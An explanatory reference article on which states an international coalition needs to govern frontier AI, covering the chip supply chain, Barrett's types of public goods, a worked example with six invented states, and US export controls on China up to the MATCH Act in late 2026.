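# How a coalition's goal determines which states it needs to govern advanced AI

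## Background: the parts of frontier AI and the states that hold them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which now write software, answer questions and work through long tasks. Producing such a model takes specialised chips, the factories and machines that make the chips, very large data centres, and an organisation that knows how to use them. No state has all of this within its borders, so governments that want a say in how the technology develops have started to form coalitions, groups of states that act together on AI by treaty or a looser arrangement. Which states a coalition needs depends on its goal, and identifying them requires knowing which states hold each part.

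### Training, compute and developers

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, and training sets those numbers. A training program runs a stretch of text through the model, compares the output with the word fragment that came next in the text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the error. Developers call this stage pre-training, and it repeats these steps over trillions of fragments. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* explains that cheaper stages follow, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts.

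Training a frontier AI model requires simple arithmetic, but an enormous amount of it. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would take more than 60,000 years on an iPhone 12, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. Developers shorten the time by splitting the work among many chips. Each chip does a share of the calculation and exchanges results with the others over fast links before they all start the next step. Developers use AI chips for this because they perform many multiplications at once, which ordinary processors do badly.

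Frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates such quantities from company filings, customs records and satellite images because few companies publish them. A hundred thousand chips would cost $3.4 billion at $34,000 each, the 2022 release price of Nvidia's H100, and would need about 100 megawatts of power at roughly 1,000 watts per chip. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that training a frontier model would take 200,000 Huawei 950 chips and that Huawei could supply 16,000, according to leaked remarks described in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

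"Compute" is the usual word for the processing power of these chips. Because chips differ so much in strength, analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing power on paper. Developers also need compute to run a model after training it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half to serve its users.

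A frontier developer is an organisation able to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's explorer covers five of the leading developers. Its median estimates of their computing power at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The order at the top is uncertain because DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. All five have American owners, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, come next.

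A developer's home state is the state whose law governs it, and the United States has used the power this gives it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

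### From design to data centre

Chip designers produce files that specify how billions of transistors, the microscopic switches that carry out the arithmetic, should be arranged on a piece of silicon. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). American companies dominate the work. By late 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, because its chips are more powerful than average. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, as does Huawei in China.

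Most of these companies send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC's factories start with wafers, discs of extremely pure silicon usually 30 centimetres across, and build up the circuit in layers. A machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, other machines etch away or add material along the pattern, and the cycle repeats. Tiny defects spoil chips, so yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, is very important.

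That skill is hard to move. TSMC plans six factories in Arizona, but only one was running by May 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). The company has 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers simple chips as well as advanced ones, so it understates TSMC's share of AI chipmaking.

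Printing the smallest features on a chip requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds machines that print with it. Chip factories also need tools to deposit, etch and inspect the layers, and the largest makers of these include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. According to Brookings, Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the American industry with goods including optics, measuring instruments, wafers and specialised materials.

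AI chips need fast access to data, so they carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies (single pieces of silicon). HBM is the most expensive component of the chip, and three companies supply nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung held 50% and 33% of the market, and the American company Micron held 18%, according to SamMobile (2026). These shares can change quickly, as Samsung had only 21% one quarter earlier. China's CXMT has reached 10% of the market for DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, up from 4% a year before, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Its production of HBM itself is at a much earlier stage.

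TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package, on a slab of silicon that carries thousands of very fine wires. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists this step, called advanced packaging, as one of the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, along with HBM and the wafers that hold the processors. Demand has exceeded supply for all three since 2023.

A stage of production is a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that they can cut others off. EUV machines are the clearest case, because they have one supplier in one country. Fabrication at TSMC is nearly as clear a case. HBM is a looser one, because three companies make it and a buyer refused by one can still try the others.

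Supplying a large share of an input does not always give a state a chokepoint. China holds about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), and Chinese companies are almost the only suppliers of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers also use. Yet the Stimson Center records that Chinese germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, while the output of AI chips, nearly all of them made by TSMC, kept rising steeply. Stockpiles, substitutes and other sellers can soften a cut-off, at least for a while. Still, chipmakers can depend even on states that neither design nor make leading AI chips. Qatar, for example, produced 34% of the world's helium, which chip factories need, until the war in Iran halted its production in 2026.

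Finished chips go into data centres, which supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need $32 billion, a plot larger than 450 football pitches and enough electricity for the population of Seattle. Sites vary widely in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

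### Who holds what

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Less than a fifth has gone to all other countries combined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but the count doesn't reflect their size, so the share of compute is the better guide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be strong in scientific supercomputing, play only marginal roles in AI supercomputers.

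Customers can use many of these chips remotely through cloud services, so a chip's location does not determine who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The state that hosts a data centre, the home state of the company that owns the chips and the home state of the developer that rents them can be three different states, each with its own legal authority over the same training run.

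| State | Main assets | Recent figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, frontier developers, data centres, chipmaking tools, some memory, large market | 72% of AI compute since 2022; 18% of HBM; 59 notable models in 2025 | Epoch AI, SamMobile, Brookings |
| China | Developers, a separate chip industry, minerals, large market | About 10% of AI compute since 2022; 35 notable models in 2025 | Epoch AI, Brookings |
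| Taiwan | Advanced fabrication and packaging | About 90% of the most advanced logic chips | Stimson Center |
| South Korea | Memory | 83% of HBM; 8 notable models in 2025 | SamMobile, Brookings |
| Netherlands | EUV machines | The only supplier | Epoch AI |
| Japan | Wafers, materials, chipmaking tools | Spread over many inputs, with no single share | Brookings |
| European Union | Large market | Access to it has changed how US technology companies behave | Brookings |

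The model counts come from South Korea's science ministry, which used Epoch AI's list of notable models. They are a rough measure because a middling model counts as much as the best one in the world.

China is developing its own version of nearly every stage of the chip chain, in part because US export controls have cut it off from much of the foreign supply. It is still far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, with HBM as the main shortage. Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are, but some of them depend on foreign hardware. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot almost certainly trained its Kimi model on Nvidia chips.

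A large consumer market is a different sort of asset, because a state can have one without making chips. The European Union has around 450 million inhabitants, and companies that want to sell to them have to follow its rules. Its own AI developers are weaker. The best known, Mistral in France, increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers. Brookings argues that regulation without independent capability only manages dependence. That may be too harsh if the aim is only to change how foreign companies behave, which Brookings itself says the European market has already done.

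Hardly any two rows of the table are alike, and a state that is strong in one is often weak in another. Japan supplies materials that chipmakers elsewhere cannot easily do without, but Noetra, its national project to build AI models for robots and industry, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to US government decisions. The Netherlands has a monopoly on EUV machines but none of the leading developers. Which states matter for AI therefore depends on the purpose, and a state that is indispensable for one purpose can be irrelevant to another.

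A coalition may want to deny advanced chips to non-member states, pause the training of frontier models, or set safety standards that developers have to meet. It may need to verify, by means that rivals accept, that the parties to an agreement are complying with it. Or its members may simply want to test AI models together.

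## What makes a state a necessary member

Moisés Naím argued in *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay in *Foreign Policy*, that a coalition should bring in the smallest number of countries that can have the largest impact on the problem. He thought very large negotiations had stopped working. The last successful worldwide trade agreement dated from 1994, when 123 countries took part, and he saw little point in trying again to get nearly 200 to agree.

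The right number of members, which Naím called the magic number, depends on the problem. For trade, Naím chose the G20, a group of rich and poor countries that accounted for 85% of the world economy. For climate change the number was also about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions. For nuclear proliferation it was 21, which covered the states with nuclear weapons, recognised or not, and several other powers that care about them. For African poverty it was about a dozen, made up of the major donors and the neediest countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Other countries could join any of these deals later if they accepted the rules.

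Tying membership to the problem is sensible, but Naím's wording does not identify a particular coalition. A coalition cannot have both the smallest number of members and the largest impact, since the 21st and 22nd largest polluters would each add to the 75%. Governments have to fix one before they can optimise the other. It makes most sense to fix the goal, such as a given cut in emissions by a given year, and then look for the groups of states that could reach it.

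Naím's lists also use different criteria. The trade and climate lists select states by their share of a total. The nuclear list is rightly not based on shares, because a state with a dozen warheads may be able to pass on the technology as well as a state with thousands. The poverty list includes both states that give money and states that receive it. For HIV/AIDS, Naím counted 19 countries with nearly two-thirds of the deaths. This identifies the states where the disease does most harm, but not those that could develop or pay for treatment. *Debating “Minilateralism”*, a reply on the international law blog Opinio Juris, asked how anyone would know the magic number, let alone which states to count towards it.

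Large shares are a good guide to which states are necessary when contributions add up, as with carbon dioxide, where saving a tonne has the same effect in any country. In many other problems, contributions do not add up this way.

### How contributions combine

The economist Scott Barrett sorted such problems into types in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), having set out much of the scheme in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Both works deal with global public goods, such as a world without smallpox. No country can be shut out of these benefits, and one country can enjoy them without leaving less for the others. Since every country benefits whether or not it helps, each has a reason to leave the work to others, and no world government exists to make them do their part. Three of Barrett's types differ in how the efforts of separate countries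 combine.

With a single best effort, one country can supply the good for everybody. *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the Carnegie Council's short introduction to a talk by Barrett, uses the example of deflecting an asteroid. Polio vaccines are a past case, where an American charity paid for the research behind both the Salk and the Sabin vaccine, and countries all over the world then used them. Barrett expects such a good to be supplied when the country that gains most from it gains more than the whole cost. If no single country gains that much but all of them together do, several have to share the cost, as European states did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN under a 1953 treaty. A best effort needs only one able state, or one group that can pay, so no particular state is necessary unless it is the only one that can do the job.

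In a weakest-link problem, the result depends on the country that does least. Smallpox was not eradicated until the last country eliminated it, so every country where the virus could survive had to take part, however small or poor. Eradication cost about $100 million on top of the cost of ordinary control and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, but it very nearly failed. The preface to the task force's volume suggests that it may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war. Sudan was not an influential power, but it could have prevented the whole effort from succeeding.

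An aggregate effort depends on the total contribution. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an aggregate effort, so Naím's percentages are the right measure. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make a difference to the climate, so a climate agreement can do without them. It can also do without some larger countries if others cut more to make up for them.

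The three types correspond to three simple formulas. If the states contribute q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ, then the amount of the good that everyone gets is:

- the largest of the q's for a single best effort,
- the smallest of the q's for a weakest link,
- the sum q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ for an aggregate effort.

Barrett gives separate chapters to mutual restraint and coordination, which depend more on what each country wants than on how contributions combine. Mutual restraint is what game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma. Every country is better off if all of them hold back, but each would most like to carry on while the others hold back. Barrett's task force paper describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and Canada to stop polluting the Great Lakes. The agreement takes effect only if both ratify it, and each complies only as long as the other does. The threat to stop complying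 is believable because neither has any reason to go on cleaning up alone. Such a deal needs every state whose refusal would leave the others better off quitting or would undo the benefit of the others' restraint.

In a coordination problem, each country wants to do what the others are doing. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 to reduce accidents involving traffic to and from its neighbours. International aviation rules ensure that pilots and air traffic controllers share a language, usually English. Nobody has to be forced to keep to such a rule once the others follow it. A few states can begin, and each one that adopts the standard gives the rest more reason to adopt it. Any one state is therefore rarely necessary, though a large one makes the standard more attractive.

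These last two types can overlap with the first three. The Montreal Protocol's ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer was both an aggregate effort and a prisoners' dilemma. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, but Barrett thinks it was mostly a matter of coordination. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one could save all its future spending on vaccination by eliminating it too, though some poor countries lacked the money and staff to do so. So we can identify the states a goal needs by looking at how contributions combine, then use the incentives to judge how hard it will be to get those states to contribute.

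AI has problems of each type. Finding better ways to test models for dangerous abilities is a best-effort problem, because once a developer in one country publishes a better method, everyone can use it. A pause in frontier training is a weakest-link problem, but only a handful of states are home to a developer that could break it, whereas almost any country could harbour smallpox. Market size adds up across countries, so a coalition that wants to influence companies through its buying power can count shares much as Naím did.

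Denying chips to an outsider fits the scheme less neatly. It is hardly a global public good, since its purpose is to withhold something. But it depends on the weakest link among the suppliers, because the outsider needs only one large enough supplier that is willing to sell.

### The facts of a problem and the choice of members

Barrett's types describe the problem that governments face. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) examines why international institutions take such different forms, including how governments choose their members. It treats membership as one of five features that states design on purpose, along with an institution's scope, how centralised it is, who controls it and how flexible its rules are.

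The article distinguishes membership from "number", the actors whose actions affect one another on a given issue. Sulphur from factories in the American Midwest causes acid rain in eastern Canada and New England, so it affects two countries. Greenhouse gases from the same factories affect far more. Negotiators don't decide how many countries a problem affects, but they do decide whom to admit, and later negotiators may have to take those decisions as given. Once the European Union had fifteen members, monetary union was a decision for those fifteen, regardless of its effects on other countries.

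Koremenos and colleagues put forward three conjectures about how states choose members. First, they expected states to restrict membership when members have strong incentives to cheat. A small group can keep the benefits to itself and exclude states that are likely to break the rules. An unreliable member does extra damage, because each time it cheats, the others may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it. Second, they expected states to restrict membership when they are unsure what other governments want, because a demanding entry test, such as NATO's military and political requirements, shows which states are serious. Third, they expected states to admit more members when the dispute is over who gets what, because more members allow more trades.

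Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal's *Rational Design* (2001) reports how the project's contributors tested these ideas on eight cases. The second and third conjectures held up in the relevant cases, although one case supported the third only after some changes. The first conjecture, that states keep clubs small when cheating is tempting, failed in all three cases that tested it. One of the three studies explains why with an example. If German factories dump chemicals into a river and the Dutch suffer downstream, an agreement that leaves Germany out does not help the Dutch.

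Three cases are not many, and two of them contradicted the conjecture only with qualifications. The river example is convincing regardless of the number of cases, because a coalition can use exclusion to discipline a state only if it can reach its goal without that state. Germany is likely to cheat, which is a reason to monitor it better or to pay it to stop, as downstream states have sometimes paid polluters.

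There is still a case for keeping out states that the goal does not need, though it is weaker than many diplomats assume. More members slow negotiations and, Barrett argues, weaken the threat of punishment, because suspending a useful agreement with many members hurts the states that suspend it. But Gilligan (2004) traces the common belief that a broader agreement must be shallower to models in which every member has to adopt the same level of policy. In a model that lets members set different levels, the trade-off disappears, at least for the class of problems studied. A state left outside may also evade or undermine the rules, which is a practical reason to admit it even if the coalition could manage without it.

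### Necessary, sufficient and minimal

A necessary member is a state without which no coalition can reach the goal. A sufficient coalition is a group of states that can reach the goal without anyone else joining. A minimal coalition is a sufficient coalition that is no longer sufficient if any one member leaves.

A state is necessary if the coalition could not reach its goal without it, even if every other possible member joined and did all it could. Even a large or powerful state is unnecessary if the others could reach the goal without it. This test assumes that an extra member never reduces what a coalition can do. That assumption is reasonable for factories and markets, but less so for negotiations, where an extra member may have a veto.

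A goal can have several minimal coalitions, and they need not be the same size. The necessary members are the states that appear in all of them. A state that appears in only some is replaceable, meaning the coalition needs either that state or a substitute. A goal may require a large coalition and still have no necessary members. A coalition can also include every necessary member and still be unable to achieve the goal because it lacks one of the replaceable ones.

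A state may become indispensable because another has stayed out. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia was not strictly necessary, since it became essential only after the American refusal, but its bargaining position was just as strong as if it had been. Governments should therefore repeat the test each time a possible member drops out.

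A coalition can be sufficient, with every factory and developer it needs, and still be unstable. In the theory of environmental treaties, a coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving. In the models that *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes, members cut pollution more as the coalition grows and less when one leaves, which gives each member a reason to stay. A necessary member has an especially strong bargaining position because the coalition cannot achieve its goal without it, so it may demand a lot in return for staying.

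Governments have other reasons to want a state involved, and it is easy to confuse them with necessity.

A useful member makes the goal cheaper or quicker to reach. Foreign governments and organisations gave about $98 million towards eradicating smallpox. The campaign needed money, but one donor's dollar bought as much vaccine as another's, so most donors were useful but replaceable. Cooperation from the countries that still had the disease was not cheap to arrange, and nothing could replace it.

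**Control over firms.** A coalition sometimes needs a country's firms to behave in a certain way but does not need its government to agree. If those firms depend on a member's technology, that member can bind them with its own law, which is called extraterritorial control. US export controls on chips work partly this way. The firms' home state is then not a necessary member, even though their conduct is essential to the goal. That could change if the firms find another supplier or their government orders them to disobey. *From Contract to Status*, a comment on an article by the legal scholar Nico Krisch, observes that a state acting alone does not need the consent of others, and describes how Krisch uses Barrett's first three types to ask when acting without consent is warranted.

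**Legitimacy.** Naím admitted that countries left out of a small group would call it undemocratic, but he thought the benefits outweighed that drawback. Opinio Juris agrees with much of the proposal but objects that it considers only effectiveness and not whether a small group has the right to set rules for others. In the same debate, the political scientist Daniel Drezner pointed to the legitimacy that existing worldwide institutions can provide. A coalition may well include states for legitimacy, but they are necessary only when its goal depends on outsiders or rivals accepting what it does. This can happen when two hostile states will admit only a third state's inspectors.

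The political scientist Ian Bremmer, also in that debate, argued that no institution can fully deal with the biggest international challenges if it leaves out China, India, Russia, Brazil and a few other rising powers. But these states are not necessary for every goal. China, India, Russia and Brazil were not needed to develop the polio vaccines, but eradicating polio requires all four, along with many less powerful countries.

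### Six invented states

The following example is this reference's own. Its states, A to F, stand for no real ones.

| State | What it has | Share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| A | The only maker of chip tools | 5% |
| B | Chip plants | 5% |
| C | Chip plants and memory plants | 10% |
| D | Memory plants and a frontier developer | 30% |
| E | A frontier developer | 25% |
| F | The trust of both D and E | 25% |

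An AI chip is useless without memory. E has no plants for either, but could build both with A's tools. The chip and memory plants need new tools from A as the old ones wear out.

Suppose some of the other states want to deny E chips for the long term. E has three independent ways to get them. It could build its own plants with A's tools, buy both chips and memory from C, or combine chips from B with memory from D. (E could also combine C's chips with D's memory, or B's chips with C's memory, but both options depend on C.) To shut E out, the coalition needs at least one member on each of the three routes, and its members have to stop their goods from reaching E through others. Only A can block the first route and only C can block the second, so both are necessary. Either B or D can block the third, so the minimal coalitions are {A, B, C} and {A, C, D}.

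A and C alone are not enough, because B and D together could still supply E. Adding F does not help, because F makes nothing that E needs, even though it has a quarter of the world market.

Now suppose the coalition wants to make chips for its own members in existing plants, without relying on outsiders. It then needs one complete route of its own, covering tools, chips and memory, and no longer has to close every route. {A, C} has all three, and so does {A, B, D}, so only A is necessary. C was indispensable for keeping chips from E, but here B and D can replace it, even though both goals involve the same factories.

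A pause in frontier training needs D and E, because each has a developer that could keep training alone. Both already own plenty of chips, so the other states could not force a pause just by refusing to sell them more. The only minimal coalition is {D, E}.

If D and E do not believe each other's promises, they will want inspections. If both would accept only inspectors from F, the minimal coalition is {D, E, F}, and F is necessary even though it has no tools, plants or developer. F would stop being necessary if D and E also agreed to accept inspectors from A.

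**Setting a standard.** Finally, suppose that a safety standard will change how developers behave if the states that adopt it hold more than 60% of the world market. C, D and E have 65% between them, and would fall to 55% or less if any one of them left, so {C, D, E} is a minimal coalition. There are six others:

- {D, E, F}, with 80%
- {C, D, F}, with 65%
- {A, B, D, E}, with 65%
- {A, B, D, F}, with 65%
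- {A, C, E, F}, with 65%
- {B, C, E, F}, with 65%

No state is in all seven. Even D, the largest market, is replaceable, because the other five states have 70% of the market. A state is necessary for a goal like this only if the other states' shares add up to no more than the threshold. With a threshold of 60%, a state would need a share of at least 40% to be necessary. If the standard needed more than 70% of the market, D would become necessary, and if it needed more than 75%, E and F would too.

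| Goal | Minimal coalitions | Necessary members |
|---|---|---|
| Deny E chips for the long term | {A, B, C} or {A, C, D} | A and C |
| Make chips for members in existing plants | {A, C} or {A, B, D} | A |
| Pause frontier training | {D, E} | D and E |
| Pause it with inspectors whom both accept | {D, E, F} | D, E and F |
| Set a standard for over 60% of the market | Seven, including {C, D, E} | None |

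A state's market share does not determine whether it is a necessary member. A has only 5% of the market but is necessary for both goals that involve chip supply. D, E and F together hold 80%, and choosing them would work for the standard and the pause. But they could not make chips with their existing plants, and they would not work as a coalition for denying chips to E, since E is one of them. E is the target of that goal but a necessary member for another.

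The answers change if A can bind foreign firms. Suppose A forbids plants that use its tools from supplying E, and the plants in B, C and D must obey because they cannot run for long without A. Then A alone can deny chips to E. C's factories matter as much as before, but C is no longer a necessary member.

Which states are necessary also depends on the deadline. If the aim is to keep chips from E for only a year, E has no time to build plants, so {B, C} or {C, D} would be enough and A would not be necessary. If the coalition wants its own chips and can wait ten years, E could build the plants with A's tools, so {A, E} would also be sufficient.

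## Denying chips to outsiders

An outsider, meaning a state outside the coalition, can get AI chips by buying them, making its own, or renting time on chips in a data centre abroad. Each route has several stages, and blocking any one of them closes the route. To deny an outsider chips, the coalition must close all three routes, but it can choose which stage of each to block. It needs every supplier at that stage, because any supplier left out could keep the route open. It doesn't need suppliers at the other stages.

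Let N(s) be the set of states with a significant supplier at stage s. A coalition C can deny chips to outsiders if every route has at least one stage s where C includes all of N(s). A state is a necessary member if it belongs to N(s) at every stage of some route, because the other states can't close that route without it.

A state can hold a chokepoint in the chip supply chain without being necessary, because the other states may be able to cut off the outsider at a different stage. No one can cut off the outsider at a stage where it already makes enough for itself. A stage is also useful only if suppliers there can refuse the outsider without refusing everyone else.

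Which chip sellers count as "significant" depends on the coalition's aim. No coalition will stop every chip from reaching outsiders. To prevent an outsider from training and running frontier AI, a coalition has to keep the outsider's chip supply well below what a frontier project needs, so very small sellers don't matter.

### Closing each route to China

American companies design nearly all the leading AI chips sold outside China, so the United States can close the buying route alone. Taiwan could come close to doing the same, because TSMC makes nearly all of those chips, but the American companies Intel and Micron could supply some replacement fabrication and memory. Because the United States has a supplier at every stage, a coalition needs it to close this route fully but does not need Taiwan.

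One way for a Chinese company to get chips is to design them and order them from a foreign factory, as Huawei did with TSMC until 2020. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel have factories able to take such an order, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from South Korean and American companies. The coalition needs both South Korea and the United States because each has companies that can make the chips and companies that supply the memory. In theory, it could do without Taiwan by withholding memory instead of fabrication. That would be risky because China's CXMT is learning to make HBM, so a prudent coalition would want Taiwan as well.

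China can also build its own factories, but these need foreign tools. Chinese companies already sell machines for etching and depositing layers, so the coalition can block this route most reliably by denying China lithography machines, which print patterns on the wafer. To deny EUV machines, the coalition needs only the Netherlands. But factories can also print fairly advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slower and spoils more chips. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines because they project the light through water, come from ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan, so the coalition needs both countries.

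To keep outsiders from renting chips, the coalition could try to enlist every state that hosts a large data centre, or it could put conditions on chip sales to those data centres. The second option needs only the United States to take part.

| Route | Best stage to close | States needed there |
|---|---|---|
| Buying finished chips | Design | United States |
| Ordering Chinese designs from foreign factories | Memory | United States and South Korea |
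| The same, if memory leaks | Fabrication | United States, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Making chips in China | Lithography machines and their upkeep | Netherlands and Japan |
| Renting chips abroad | Sale of chips to data centres | United States |

The table doesn't include the European Union's market, Britain's researchers or India's engineers. Four states are necessary if the foreign suppliers' conduct depends entirely on their own governments, an assumption that American law weakens.

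### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of American tools for making advanced chips. It could cut off finished chips on its own, but not tools, because ASML and the Japanese toolmakers could still fill their Chinese orders while American toolmakers lost theirs.

The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an arrangement in January 2023 to close that gap, though they never published its terms. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for its more advanced immersion machines in September. Chinese chipmakers had time to stock up before the rules took effect. China still accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2024, partly because ASML was catching up on old orders.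 The Netherlands has since tightened its rules several times (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including memory made in South Korea. It also claimed authority over more foreign-made chipmaking tools, but exempted Dutch and Japanese tools because the Netherlands and Japan had their own controls.

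American policy on finished chips has been less steady. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. When Commerce banned those in October 2023, Nvidia designed an even weaker one, the H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 to China. Senate Democrats were still pressing him over his dealings with China when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

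According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the United States was still considering H200 sales case by case in early December 2026 and withholding the next generation, Blackwell. Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence, though less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion from China in its latest quarter. The United States has therefore made the most important decisions about leaks through sales. A coalition that includes every necessary state can still fail to deny chips to outsiders if one member decides to sell them.

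### The MATCH Act

Senators from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. Its supporters think the Dutch and Japanese controls still have large gaps. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that these gaps let Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of older DUV machines and use them to make advanced chips.

The bill would bar exports of certain "chokepoint" tools to any buyer in China. These include immersion DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The original text also named cryogenic etching tools, which carve very deep holes at low temperature, but an amendment removed them. The bill would also treat every plant run by five Chinese companies as off limits. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH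 Act* lists the companies as CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, and describes a complete cut-off of foreign exports, servicing and technical support.

Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies' equipment, as the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) explains.

A version that a Republican congressman filed in June as an amendment to the House defence bill spells out the steps in more detail. In Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the timetable is slower:

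- Within 90 days, US agencies list the key tools and the Chinese plants they want to cut off, in consultation with allies.
- Within 120 days, they report to Congress on their diplomacy, including which allies have not adopted the controls and what incentives might help.
- Within 240 days, they certify that all allied suppliers have equivalent controls, or name those that don't. Commerce may extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
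- If they cannot certify this, Commerce extends American controls to tools from the countries named.

Commerce could lift those controls once an ally adopted its own, and would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. The section would expire after five years. Baumgartner's text exempts existing plants in China that foreign companies own and operate.

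If a president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the 150-day version would give allies until 30 May 2027. Baumgartner's would give them until 28 August, or 27 October with the extension. A later deadline gives Chinese factories more time to stockpile, and Baumgartner's text requires Commerce to weigh that risk before granting the extension.

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so supporters of other bills try to attach them to it. The House passed its version of the 2027 act in July on a mostly party-line vote while the Senate's version stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved that month to add the MATCH Act and two other chip measures to the bill, and that Beijing called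 the curbs a threat to global supply chains.

One of the companion measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The other, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for AI chips sold abroad.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the whole package for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Negotiators had already softened the servicing rule, so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China rather than being banned from doing so. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that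 Congress aims to hold the final vote before its year-end recess. As of 5 December, the MATCH Act is close to becoming law.

In mid-November, the Dutch foreign ministry objected that extraterritorial measures are unacceptable between partners. On 26 November, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the government's main priority was to get the act out of the defence bill, because its inclusion there made it much more likely to pass. *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes him as saying that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". He added that if the act passed anyway, the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce it.

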